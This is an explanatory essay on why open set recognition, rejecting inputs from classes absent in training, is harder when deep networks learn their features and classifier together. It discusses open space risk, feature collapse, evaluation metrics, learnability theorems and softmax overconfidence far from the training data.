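# Why open set recognition is harder when deep networks learn features and classifier together

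## What does it take to reject an unknown class?

Open set recognition is a classification task in which some test inputs belong to classes absent from the training data. The classifier has to name an input's class if it learned that class from labelled examples, and reject the input otherwise. Researchers have mostly tested image classifiers only on naming known classes. In the usual closed-set test, every image belongs to one of the training classes, so a classifier that always returns its best guess loses no accuracy by lacking a "none of these" answer.

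*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the task its first formal definition and illustrated it with dogs. A classifier might learn from photographs of dogs, frogs and birds, and then receive one of a raccoon. Dogs, frogs and birds are the known classes, which have labelled training examples and which the system must name. The raccoon belongs to an unknown class, so the system should reject it, but it must still label the next dog "dog". Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since a system that rejects everything never mistakes a raccoon for a dog, and a system that rejects nothing keeps all its accuracy on dogs.

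Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is. It depends on how many classes appear in training, how many appear in testing, and how many are targets that the system must identify:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}$$

With three training classes, all of them targets, and a test that adds owls and raccoons, openness is 1 − √(6/8), or about 13%. Openness depends only on the numbers of classes, so adding fire engines instead of raccoons would give the same value, even though a raccoon is far easier to mistake for a dog.

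The 2013 definition covers one class of interest at a time, with the other training classes as negative examples. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) called the multi-class version the overarching problem. That version applies to deep networks because they score all their classes together.

### Neighbouring tasks

Rejection is much older than open set recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for trading errors against rejections. The rule computes the probability of each class given the input and rejects the input if the largest probability falls below a threshold. A photograph from a dark garden might get 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for frog, and a cautious system should reject it. But the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and they can only be right if the list of classes is complete. Suppose a classifier trained only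 on dogs, frogs and birds is given a photograph of a raccoon. It must divide all its probability among those three classes, and because a raccoon has fur and four legs and looks much more like a dog than a frog or a bird, it may well put 0.97 on dog, in which case Chow's rule would accept the raccoon as a dog.

Boult and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", and add that unknowns need not look uncertain to a learning system. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) make the point formally in *The Extreme Value Machine*. If a system is trained on M classes and Ω more appear at test time, the correct probabilities range over M + Ω classes, and nobody can model that distribution because there is no data from the Ω unknown classes. Boult and colleagues are equally skeptical of the other traditional approach, a background or "garbage" class for everything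 of no interest. Scheirer and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can gather a fair sample of everything that is not a dog, even though a fair sample of dogs is possible.

Anomaly detection tests only whether an input fits the training data as a whole, without assigning it to a class. It can serve as one component of open set recognition. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes a design in which a one-class detector first screens inputs against the entire training set, and an ordinary classifier then classifies those that pass.

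Out-of-distribution detection is broader than open set recognition because it covers any input unlike the training data, whatever the reason. Researchers often test it with images from a different dataset. A charcoal sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, yet its class is known and "dog" is the right answer. By contrast, a photograph of a raccoon taken in the same garden and with the same camera as the training photographs is unusual only in its class.

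### Open space risk

The mistake with the raccoon has a geometric description. Before it classifies an image, a system turns the image into a feature vector, a list of d numbers, so that every image becomes a point in a d-dimensional space. The training examples occupy a small part of that space. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all of them open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there. Open space risk measures how much of what the classifier accepts lies in that region:

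$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is a point in feature space, and f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. The numerator integral is the volume of accepted open space, and the denominator integral is the volume of everything accepted. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) defines O as the part of S_o that remains after removing a small ball of radius r around every training example. The choice of r is a matter of judgement.

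Scheirer and colleagues define open set recognition as minimising this risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Without the error term, a classifier could reduce the risk by accepting almost nothing.

A linear classifier does badly on this measure. The support vector machine, in its linear form, finds the plane that leaves the widest gap between two sets of training examples, and accepts everything on one side of it. The plane that separates dogs from frogs and birds therefore also gives the dog label to every point behind the dogs, however remote. To see what this costs, put all the training data in a ball of radius r_y and let the surrounding ball S_o have radius r_o. If the plane runs through the common centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the risk is

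$$1-\left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^{d}$$

In two dimensions, an outer ball ten times as wide gives a risk of 0.99. In 100 dimensions, an outer ball only 10% wider gives a risk of more than 0.9999. Nothing limits r_o, and as r_o grows, the risk tends to its maximum of 1.

The literature nevertheless describes such classifiers as having unbounded risk, which is confusing because the risk is a fraction. The term refers to the accepted region, which is unbounded and whose open part has infinite volume. Mendes Júnior and colleagues use "bounded open space risk" to mean that the classifier accepts only a bounded region of feature space.

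The risk depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Bendale and Boult, like Rudd and colleagues, keep the 2013 denominator, the volume of everything accepted, so the risk can never exceed 1. Dividing by only the accepted volume near the training data would remove that limit, and a linear classifier would then literally have "unbounded risk". Scheirer and colleagues, who call their formula only one theoretical possibility, appear to use yet another denominator when they present their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine. This classifier adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. A slab's share of a ball shrinks to nothing as the ball grows, so they conclude that its risk is zero. That holds if one divides by the volume of the whole ball. If one divides by the accepted volume, as their own formula does, the slab's risk in the limit is no lower than the half-space's,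 because the slab extends forever sideways and nearly all of it is far from any dog. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) makes a similar objection, that the slab reduces the risk to some extent but still occupies infinite space.

### Acceptance that falls with distance

The accepted region is finite only if it ends somewhere in every direction. Scheirer and colleagues built this requirement into their 2014 compact abating probability model. "Abating" means that the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves away from the training data.

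A threshold can then keep the classifier from accepting points in open space. Let s be the distance from a point to the nearest training example of the class, and suppose the probability at that point is never more than g(s), where g falls steadily to zero. The classifier accepts the point only if the probability reaches a threshold δ. Every accepted point therefore lies no farther from a training example than the distance at which g drops to δ, so the accepted region fits inside a finite number of balls, one around each example. Raising δ shrinks the balls. Once they are no larger than the radius r that counts as "near", no accepted point lies in open space and the risk is zero.

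Bendale and Boult proved that a sum of abating models with non-negative weights also has a threshold that brings the risk down to any chosen level. They warned, however, that at the threshold with zero risk, the classifier may have little or no ability to generalise. A new photograph of a dog also lies some distance from the training photographs, so balls tight enough to exclude every raccoon may exclude the dog too. The theorem proves only that a safe threshold exists, so the classifier's usefulness at that threshold has to be tested empirically.

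Not every score threshold manages open space risk. Bendale and Boult note that rejecting points close to the plane of a linear support vector machine does not. The score is the distance from the plane, so it keeps rising as a point moves out past the dogs, and the most remote points get the most confident labels.

Even a score that decays can fail if it decays to the wrong value. Mendes Júnior and colleagues show this for the support vector machine with a radial kernel, a non-linear version that compares each new point with stored training examples:

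$$f(x)=\text{sign}\left(\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b\right)$$

Each x_i is a training example, y_i is +1 if it belongs to the class and −1 if it does not, α_i is a non-negative weight learned in training, γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance, and b is the bias term. Far from all the training examples, every exponential approaches zero, so the score approaches b. The classifier therefore rejects everything sufficiently far away if b is negative, which makes the accepted region bounded, and accepts it if b is positive. If b = 0, the outcome depends on whether the sum approaches zero from above or below, so rejection is not guaranteed.

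A system with one such classifier per class therefore needs a negative bias in each classifier to ensure that every class has a bounded region. Ordinary training can produce a positive or negative bias, depending on the data. In a two-dimensional illustration by Mendes Júnior and colleagues, one class has a positive bias, and all points far from the training set are assigned to it. Their variant adds the bias term to the training objective, and a high enough weight on that term guarantees a bounded region for each class.

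The extreme value machine of Rudd and colleagues gives every training example its own rate of decay. For an example x_i, the method finds a fixed number of the closest examples from other classes and halves their distances, since a boundary between two points would run halfway. Extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima, implies under mild conditions that the smallest of these half-distances follow a Weibull distribution with some shape κ_i and scale λ_i. The probability that a new point x belongs with x_i is then

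$$\Psi(x_i,x)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

The probability for a class is the highest value of Ψ among that class's examples. The system labels x with the most probable class if that class's probability reaches the threshold δ, and otherwise returns "unknown". With a scale of 1 and a shape of 2, a threshold of 0.5 accepts points up to 0.83 away from the example, and a threshold of 0.01 accepts points up to 2.15. Rudd and colleagues propose choosing δ by hiding some of the training classes in turn and treating them as unknown.

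The width of each ball depends only on distances to other known classes. If the nearest frog is far from a given dog, the ball around that dog is wide, and we can't tell from the training data whether raccoons fall inside it. The guarantee only covers volume far from the known examples, so a raccoon close to the dog may still be accepted.

### Features that the network makes for itself

So far the theory has treated the feature vector as fixed, as it is when an engineer designs the features before training a classifier. A deep network learns its own features. Its encoder, which is the whole network up to the last layer, maps an input to a feature vector z. The last layer then computes one score per class, called a logit. Logit k is usually a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w_k · z + b_k, where the weights w_k and the constant b_k belong to class k. Softmax exponentiates the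 logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the encoder and the last layer together to reduce errors on the known classes.

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for dog, frog and bird give dog a softmax probability of about 0.94. The largest probability is called the softmax confidence, and the largest logit, here 4, is called the maximum logit score. Either can serve as a rejection score, with a low value taken to mean "unknown". Adding 10 to all three logits raises the maximum logit score to 14 but leaves the softmax confidence at 0.94. Bendale and Boult distrust softmax's division by a total over the classes, because it assumes that those are all the classes there are.

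Bendale and Boult extended their guarantee to features that have passed through a linear map, but their theorem does not cover features from an encoder, which is not a linear map. Even with a linear map, if the map discards dimensions, a small risk in the reduced space can correspond to a risk in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions lost.

*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija, Boult and colleagues, 2020) argues that deep networks pass the test of bounded risk almost automatically. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the features do too. Every image therefore lands inside some finite box in feature space, and a classifier that rejects whatever falls outside the box has bounded open space risk.

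The argument is valid, but it shows how weak the requirement is. No image can land outside the box, so the extra rule never rejects one, whether it shows a raccoon or anything else. Jafarzadeh and colleagues themselves relay the suggestion that overlapping features are at least as big a problem for deep networks as features that lie far away. Once an encoder produces the features, a bound on volume therefore does little to reject unknowns, and rejection depends on where the encoder puts the raccoon. The claim that joint learning makes the task harder applies to this placement. In 2019, Boult and colleagues judged existing techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, "especially for deep networks".

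### Scoring a system that can reject

In a hypothetical test, five inputs each get a rejection score, where a high score means "known". Three belong to known classes and score 9, 7 and 4. The classifier labels the inputs scoring 9 and 4 correctly but mistakes the one scoring 7, a dog, for a frog. The other two belong to unknown classes and score 6 and 3.

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Three known and two unknown inputs make six pairs. The known input scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 4 and the unknown input scores 6. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

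The classifier's mislabeling of the dog as a frog did not affect that calculation. With the same scores, AUROC would still be 5/6 if the classifier had labeled the dog correctly or mislabeled all three known inputs. AUROC measures how well the score separates known from unknown inputs, but not the other half of the task, which is labeling the known inputs correctly.

Dhamija and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the open-set classification rate curve, which counts both halves. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. For the five inputs:

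| Threshold | Known inputs accepted and correctly named | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |

At threshold 5, the system accepts the known inputs at 9 and 7 but names only the first correctly, so the share is one third. It also accepts the unknown input at 6, which is half of the unknowns. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 therefore adds only one misnamed dog and one unknown. That dog still raises AUROC, because its score of 7 is higher than both unknown scores.

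At threshold 2 the system rejects nothing, so the curve ends at two thirds, which is the closed-set accuracy (accuracy on known classes without rejection). A classifier that labels known inputs more accurately can therefore raise the curve without separating known from unknown inputs any better. Attributing a gain on this measure to better rejection requires checking closed-set accuracy first.

*Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compares methods at a single point on the curve. It fixes the share of unknown inputs that a system may accept, then measures how many known cases each method diagnoses correctly. This suits a clinic, where accepting an unknown disease means giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. AUROC doesn't set such a limit, because it combines results from every threshold, including those that accept most of the unknowns.

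Both measures need unknown inputs to test on, but as Scheirer and colleagues observe, the "unknown" classes in any evaluation are really known ones that the experimenter has kept out of training. The result therefore depends on the choice of classes as much as on the method, so a high score for rejecting fire engines is poor evidence that the method will reject raccoons.

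## What is lost when features and classifier are learned together?

Limiting open space risk helps against a raccoon only if a photograph unlike the training photographs also gets a feature vector unlike theirs. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues argue that this more or less holds for features an engineer fixes in advance, but fails for features a deep network learns. They consider open set recognition well formulated when the features are fixed and explainable, but more difficult and still largely unsolved when the network learns its features and classifier together.

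When features are fixed in advance, their response to a change in the image can be worked out. For example, if the features are an image's average colour and a histogram of its edge directions, darkening the image lowers the colour values by a known amount, and a small scratch adds a few edges and barely changes the histogram. The images that are far from the training data in input space are therefore roughly the same ones that are far from it in feature space. A learned encoder passes the image through millions of adjustable weights, and ordinary training does not make the two distances agree.

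Two kinds of artificial image show how poorly distance in feature space can match distance in input space. A fooling image looks like noise or an abstract pattern to a person, but the network gives it a known label with high confidence. It is far from every training photograph in input space but close to some of them in feature space. An adversarial example is an ordinary photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, yet its feature vector moves far enough to change the label. Because people construct both deliberately, they show that the mismatch is possible but not how often it occurs with ordinary photographs.

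*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) writes the missing link as a pair of inequalities, called the bi-Lipschitz condition:

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,x')$$

Here h is the encoder, d(x, x′) is a meaningful distance between two inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the features, as happens with an adversarial example. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, in which the encoder maps very different inputs to nearly the same features.

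Ordinary image classifiers do not satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that a network with downsampling layers, which reduce the image's resolution, cannot be bi-Lipschitz. Such a network always loses some differences between images, and its ability to reject unknown classes depends on which differences it loses.

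### Directions that the loss ignores

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. To see which differences this preserves, let z be the feature vector, w_k the weight vector of class k, p_k its softmax probability and y the correct class. The loss L changes with the features as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\sum_k \big(p_k-[k=y]\big)\,w_k$$

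The bracket [k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training changes the encoder to move z against this gradient, towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of the other classes. Because the coefficients sum to zero, the gradient is always a combination of differences between class weight vectors. K classes give at most K − 1 independent differences. If a network for dogs, frogs and birds has 512 features, the loss at any moment depends on z along only two directions. Moving z in any of the other 510 directions leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

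Suppose that early in training, one part of the encoder responds to ringed tails. No dog, frog or bird in the training set has one, so no training image triggers this response and the loss does not strengthen it. Weight decay, a penalty used in most training that slowly shrinks all weights, can then erase it. Another part responds to background brightness, which varies between photographs but is unrelated to the class. This response only adds noise to the logits, so training reduces the loss by suppressing it. A response to fur separates dogs from frogs and birds, so training amplifies it. As a result, the raccoon's features reflect its fur but not its tail, and they closely resemble a dog's features.

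Cross-entropy allows an encoder to discard information that has no effect on the loss, but doesn't force it to. The encoder may still carry such information because its random starting weights passed it along, or because the filters that carry it also help separate known classes.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result for a different training objective. They study encoders trained together with a Gaussian process, a model whose confidence normally drops with distance from the training data. The objective contains a complexity penalty, the log-determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. They prove that minimising this penalty pushes features together, because the determinant shrinks towards zero as the features line up. Cross-entropy has no such term,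 so the proof does not apply to an ordinary classifier.

Ordinary classifiers do show neural collapse. Late in training, when the training error has stopped falling but the loss has not, the examples of each class converge on a single point in feature space. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as closely related to but distinct from feature collapse. Neural collapse concerns training examples that share a label, such as two dogs, which a classifier can treat alike without misclassifying them, whereas feature collapse can involve any two different inputs, including a dog and a raccoon.

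Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate the harmful case with a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. In the intermediate layers, the vectors for the mouse and a cat are still far apart. By the last layer before the classifier, the difference has collapsed, and the network labels the mouse a cat. The later layers have removed the information needed to reject the mouse. To find where this happens, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance at each layer and treat a ratio below 0.2 as a warning. The ratio is computed only from known classes, so it is indirect evidence of what happens to unknown ones such as the mouse.

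Closed-set accuracy does not reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks trained on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Both classify about 99% of points correctly, and the collapse is visible only in a plot of their features.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a similar pattern on photographs. They trained two Gaussian-process methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested whether the methods could tell these images from photographs of house numbers. With the same type of unconstrained encoder, the methods had accuracies of 93.6% and 93.7%, but their AUROCs were 0.498, no better than chance, and 0.876. With encoders built to limit collapse, both methods had AUROCs of about 0.96, though the network architecture also changed, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

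### A bounded region that contains an infinite strip

A two-dimensional example shows how collapse undoes a bound on open space risk. Let one known class sit at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and let the encoder compute a single feature, z = a·x₁ + b·x₂. The gradient for b is a sum of terms, one per training example, each multiplied by that example's x₂. Every x₂ in the training data is 0, so the gradient is 0 and only weight decay changes b, shrinking it to 0. If we set a to 1 for convenience, the trained encoder outputs x₁. The two classes then get the features −1 and 1, and the classifier separates them perfectly.

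Now an unknown input arrives at (1, 5). Its feature is 1, exactly the same as that of the second class.

Suppose the system accepts an input as the second class only if its feature lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This region is bounded in feature space, and its open space risk there is zero if 0.5 is the radius that counts as "near". But in input space, the same rule accepts every point whose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, whatever its x₂. These points form an infinitely long strip, the same shape as the slab of the 1-vs-set machine.

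Limiting the range of inputs, as pixel values are limited, makes the strip finite but does little to solve the problem. If x₂ can only run from −10 to 10, the strip has an area of 20, while the disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) has an area of about 0.79. So about 96% of the region the system accepts as the second class is open space in the original coordinates, although none of it is open space in the feature.

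A narrower interval does not help either, since any interval that accepts the second class contains the value 1 and therefore accepts (1, 5). A different rejection score does not help if it is computed from the feature alone, because it gives (1, 0) and (1, 5) the same value. For unknowns directly above the second class, the AUROC of such a score against that class is 0.5. But a ball around the training data in the original coordinates rejects (1, 5), which is 5 units away from (1, 0).

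Trained networks can produce much the same result without hand-picked coordinates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an unconstrained network to separate two round clouds of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network collapsed the plane almost onto a single line, and one point that had been far from both classes landed on top of the class data.

Image classifiers should not simply measure distance between pixels because, as van Amersfoort and colleagues note, distance in input space is less meaningful for images and other high-dimensional data. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values but not the dog, and a photograph of a raccoon in the same pose may well be closer to the original than the shifted photograph is. The original coordinates happen to work in the strip example, but photographs require an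 encoder that ignores the shift and still represents the tail.

### The missing examples of unknown classes

Whatever the encoder does, the training data in the strip example don't determine whether the second class extends upwards. The point (1, 5) could be a raccoon or a dog photographed in unusual light. A learner with access to both coordinates can detect that the point is far from the training data, but it still needs an assumption about how far a class can extend.

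Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setting, the learner trains only on known classes and does not know what share of the test inputs will come from other classes. It chooses a classifier from a given family, such as all networks of a given size. They call the problem learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest error possible within the family, at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration.

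The problem is not learnable across every conceivable situation if the family of classifiers contains at least two different rules for accepting and rejecting, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose a fifth of the known inputs and a fifth of the unknown inputs fall in a shared region where they look identical, and let α be the share of unknowns at test time. Accepting everything in that region adds 0.2α to the error rate, and rejecting everything adds 0.2(1 − α), so accepting is better when α is below one half and rejecting is better when it is above. No single classifier is best for every α, and the training data contain no unknown inputs from which a learner could estimate α or detect the shared region.

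More surprisingly, the problem can remain unlearnable even if known and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- For every possible input, the family contains at least one classifier that rejects it.
- The family's rules for accepting and rejecting have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family can produce. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability.
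- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a classifier in the family may accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size typically meet all three when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks and for detectors that put a threshold on softmax confidence, some architecture makes the non-overlapping problem learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy that in principle, because each pixel takes one of a fixed set of values. A learner can always succeed on a finite set by accepting only inputs it has already seen, but for photographs this would take an impractically large training set. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapted the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again proved several impossibility theorems.

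Fang and colleagues show that the problem becomes learnable with a suitable family of classifiers if every unknown input lies more than some fixed distance τ from all known inputs. They say it may not be learnable when unknown classes resemble known ones, and they leave a theory of such cases as an open question.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) sharpened both halves of this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They proved that a lack of overlap is not always enough, even if the learner can use any classifier and the number of examples it needs can vary between situations. With a gap of τ, detection is learnable, though the number of examples needed may still vary. If the known inputs also lie in a region of limited diameter, one sample size works for every situation.

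Their learner accepts an input only if it could not be unknown in any situation compatible with the training examples. With a guaranteed gap of τ, this means accepting everything within τ of a training example, much as in the earlier theory of open space risk. In the strip example, a gap of 2 would be enough to justify rejecting (1, 5).

None of these theorems involves a learned encoder. Fang and colleagues use "feature space" to mean the set from which inputs come, so their impossibility result would apply equally to a classifier that uses hand-designed features. The result establishes that a lack of examples from unknown classes hampers any learner, but it does not show that learning features and classifier together makes the problem worse.

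The theorems do, however, help to explain how it could. The known input (1, 0) and the unknown input (1, 5) are 5 units apart, which is the favourable case with a gap. Once the encoder has reduced both to the number 1, they overlap completely, which is the unfavourable case. A rejection rule that uses only the features cannot tell them apart, although a rule that uses the inputs could. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that known and unknown data are often separated "in the representation space of a suitably trained neural network", but that separation depends on how the network is trained.

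### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) update the 2019 argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes unknown classes. Feature-based methods can measure only whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based methods can measure only whether the choice between known labels is uncertain, neither of which is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

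Their simplest test resembles the raccoon problem. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached an accuracy of 0.95. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', since the task had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. They used the Mahalanobis distance as a rejection score. This is the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class average, rescaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. The score achieved an AUROC of 0.537.

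The confusion can occur even when a person would see no resemblance between the classes. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on only cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. With two known classes, the loss rewards one direction in feature space, and an image of a dog must fall somewhere along it.

But a network with two or three classes is an extreme case, and an encoder trained on a thousand classes must keep far more distinctions. So Li and colleagues examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their unknown inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains other ImageNet classes, and from two other datasets, one of textures and one of plants and animals. They then split the error of the Mahalanobis distance into parts, which comes close to separating the two causes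 of difficulty.

To find the first part, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to tell known from unknown inputs using their features and the correct answers. Real systems don't have labeled unknown inputs to learn from. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown inputs in the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable features. Supplying unknown examples to the rejection rule did not remove this error, so it must come from the features.

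Calling the error "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some inputs that the oracle confuses. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance. Still, on ImageNet-OOD the error stayed above 5% even for the largest model they tested, an encoder pretrained on internet-scale data.

The second part comes from irrelevant features. The encoder has kept the distinction, but the distance mixes it with many other directions that don't help identify unknown inputs. Li and colleagues used the unknown inputs to choose how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) the distance should use, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best number depended on the unknowns. For one network, the 32 components that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection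 considerably worse on the other two datasets. The loss from irrelevant features is due to missing examples, since a learner that had seen the right unknowns could have avoided it. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

Fitting the encoder to the known classes contributes substantially to the error in these tests, but it is often not the larger cause. The two causes are also less independent than the split suggests. If the training set had included raccoons, the encoder might have kept information about the tail, so the lack of unknown examples also helps explain why the features are indistinguishable. With fixed features, leaving out raccoons affects only the rejection rule, while with joint learning it also affects the features.

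If known and unknown inputs overlap in the features, their logit-based scores overlap too. When Li and colleagues set the softmax confidence threshold to accept 95% of known inputs, it also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones on average across 14 pretrained networks and the three datasets. The maximum logit score and two other logit-based scores did little better, with averages above 60%. Their results also support the remark by Boult and colleagues that uncertain is not unknown. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and could carry several labels, so networks are rightly unsure about them. When these known images were compared with the unknown images in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

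One result in the paper, which Li and colleagues count as a failure of detection, does not bear on open set recognition. At a threshold that accepted 95% of its own test data, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also accepted about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so an open set recognition system should accept those inputs and label them.

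### Hand-designed features discard information too

One can object that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. A histogram of edge directions discards colour, so a red ball and a green ball get the same features. If an engineer had decided in advance to measure only x₁, the strip would still be infinite. A bound on open space risk in a hand-designed feature space also applies only in that space.

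Researchers were aware of this before deep features became standard. In *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, written while the first formal definition of open set recognition was still in press, Denzler, Rodner and colleagues list the field's main problems, starting with finding features that both tell known objects apart and separate them from unknown ones. They even recommend a method that deliberately collapses classes, transforming the features so that all training examples of a class land on a single point and the distances between classes are as large as possible. They think this helps because a class that occupies one point leaves space for unknowns in every direction.

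Features were already being fitted to the known classes before deep networks, as this method shows. The method assumes that unknown inputs will land away from the points that represent the known classes. If dogs are a known class and raccoons are not, pulling images of dogs together in feature space does no harm as long as images of raccoons are not pulled in with them.

Detecting unknowns requires discarding some information. Li and colleagues point out that every new input differs from the training inputs in some way, so a detector has to ignore most differences. They imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that tracks the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. That rating is useless for spotting other animals, and a coarser description with just "dog" and "cat"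 would work better. How coarse the description should be depends on which unknowns the detector is meant to reject.

The objection therefore rules out the simplest reading of the 2019 claim, that fixed features preserve the input and learned features don't. But the two still lose information in different ways. The histogram discards colour whether the known classes are dogs and frogs or cars and trucks, so the information it discards has no particular tendency to be what distinguishes the unknown class. Joint training rewards an encoder only for keeping what separates the known classes, so the encoder can drop a trait that only raccoons have without increasing its training loss.

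The engineer also knows what the histogram leaves out. If colour turns out to matter for rejecting unknowns, the engineer can easily add a colour feature, just as adding x₂ would close off the strip. Nobody can tell from an encoder's weights which traits it has dropped, or use the training data to detect the loss of a trait that no known class has.

These arguments are about risk and do not establish that hand-designed features reject raccoons better. A crude histogram may confuse a raccoon with a dog more often than a deep network does, because it records so little about either. Li and colleagues tested only learned features, so their error figures cannot show which kind of feature does better.

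## Why is softmax confident far from the training data?

An encoder that discards the raccoon's tail gives the raccoon the features of a dog. Even if the encoder keeps the difference and gives an unusual input unusual features, softmax confidence can still fail as a rejection score. In a common type of network, it approaches 1 when an input moves far enough from the training data.

A classifier with two classes and one feature x shows how softmax can be confident far from the training data. Let the dog logit be 2x and the frog logit 0, with the training dogs near x = 1 and the training frogs near x = −1. The softmax probability of dog is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.9975 at x = 3, where there are no training examples. Any threshold that accepts a typical dog therefore also accepts an input at x = 3. A linear support vector machine has the same problem, because its score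 keeps rising as x increases beyond the training dogs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that large ReLU networks behave like this small example when the input is far enough from the training data.

### From flat pieces to full confidence

The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it either copies its input or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, and its logits are an affine function of the input:

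$$f(x)=Vx+a$$

The matrix V has one row v_k per class, and the vector a has one constant a_k per class. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so it consists of finitely many affine pieces. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that may extend to infinity. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

As a number α grows, the points αx trace a ray from the origin through the input x. A straight line that leaves a convex polytope cannot enter it again, and there are only finitely many polytopes, so the ray crosses only finitely many borders. Beyond some value of α, it stays in one polytope.

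Inside that last polytope, logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k, so it changes at the constant rate v_k · x. If class m has the highest rate, its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}\exp\big(-\alpha\,(v_m-v_k)\cdot x+a_k-a_m\big)}$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as α grows, so the probability tends to 1. If three classes have logits that grow at rates of 2, 1.5 and 0, the gap between the top two is 0.5α, ignoring constants. At α = 14 the gap is 7 and the confidence is 0.999. The predicted class depends on the direction of the ray, and the input need not resemble any member of that class.

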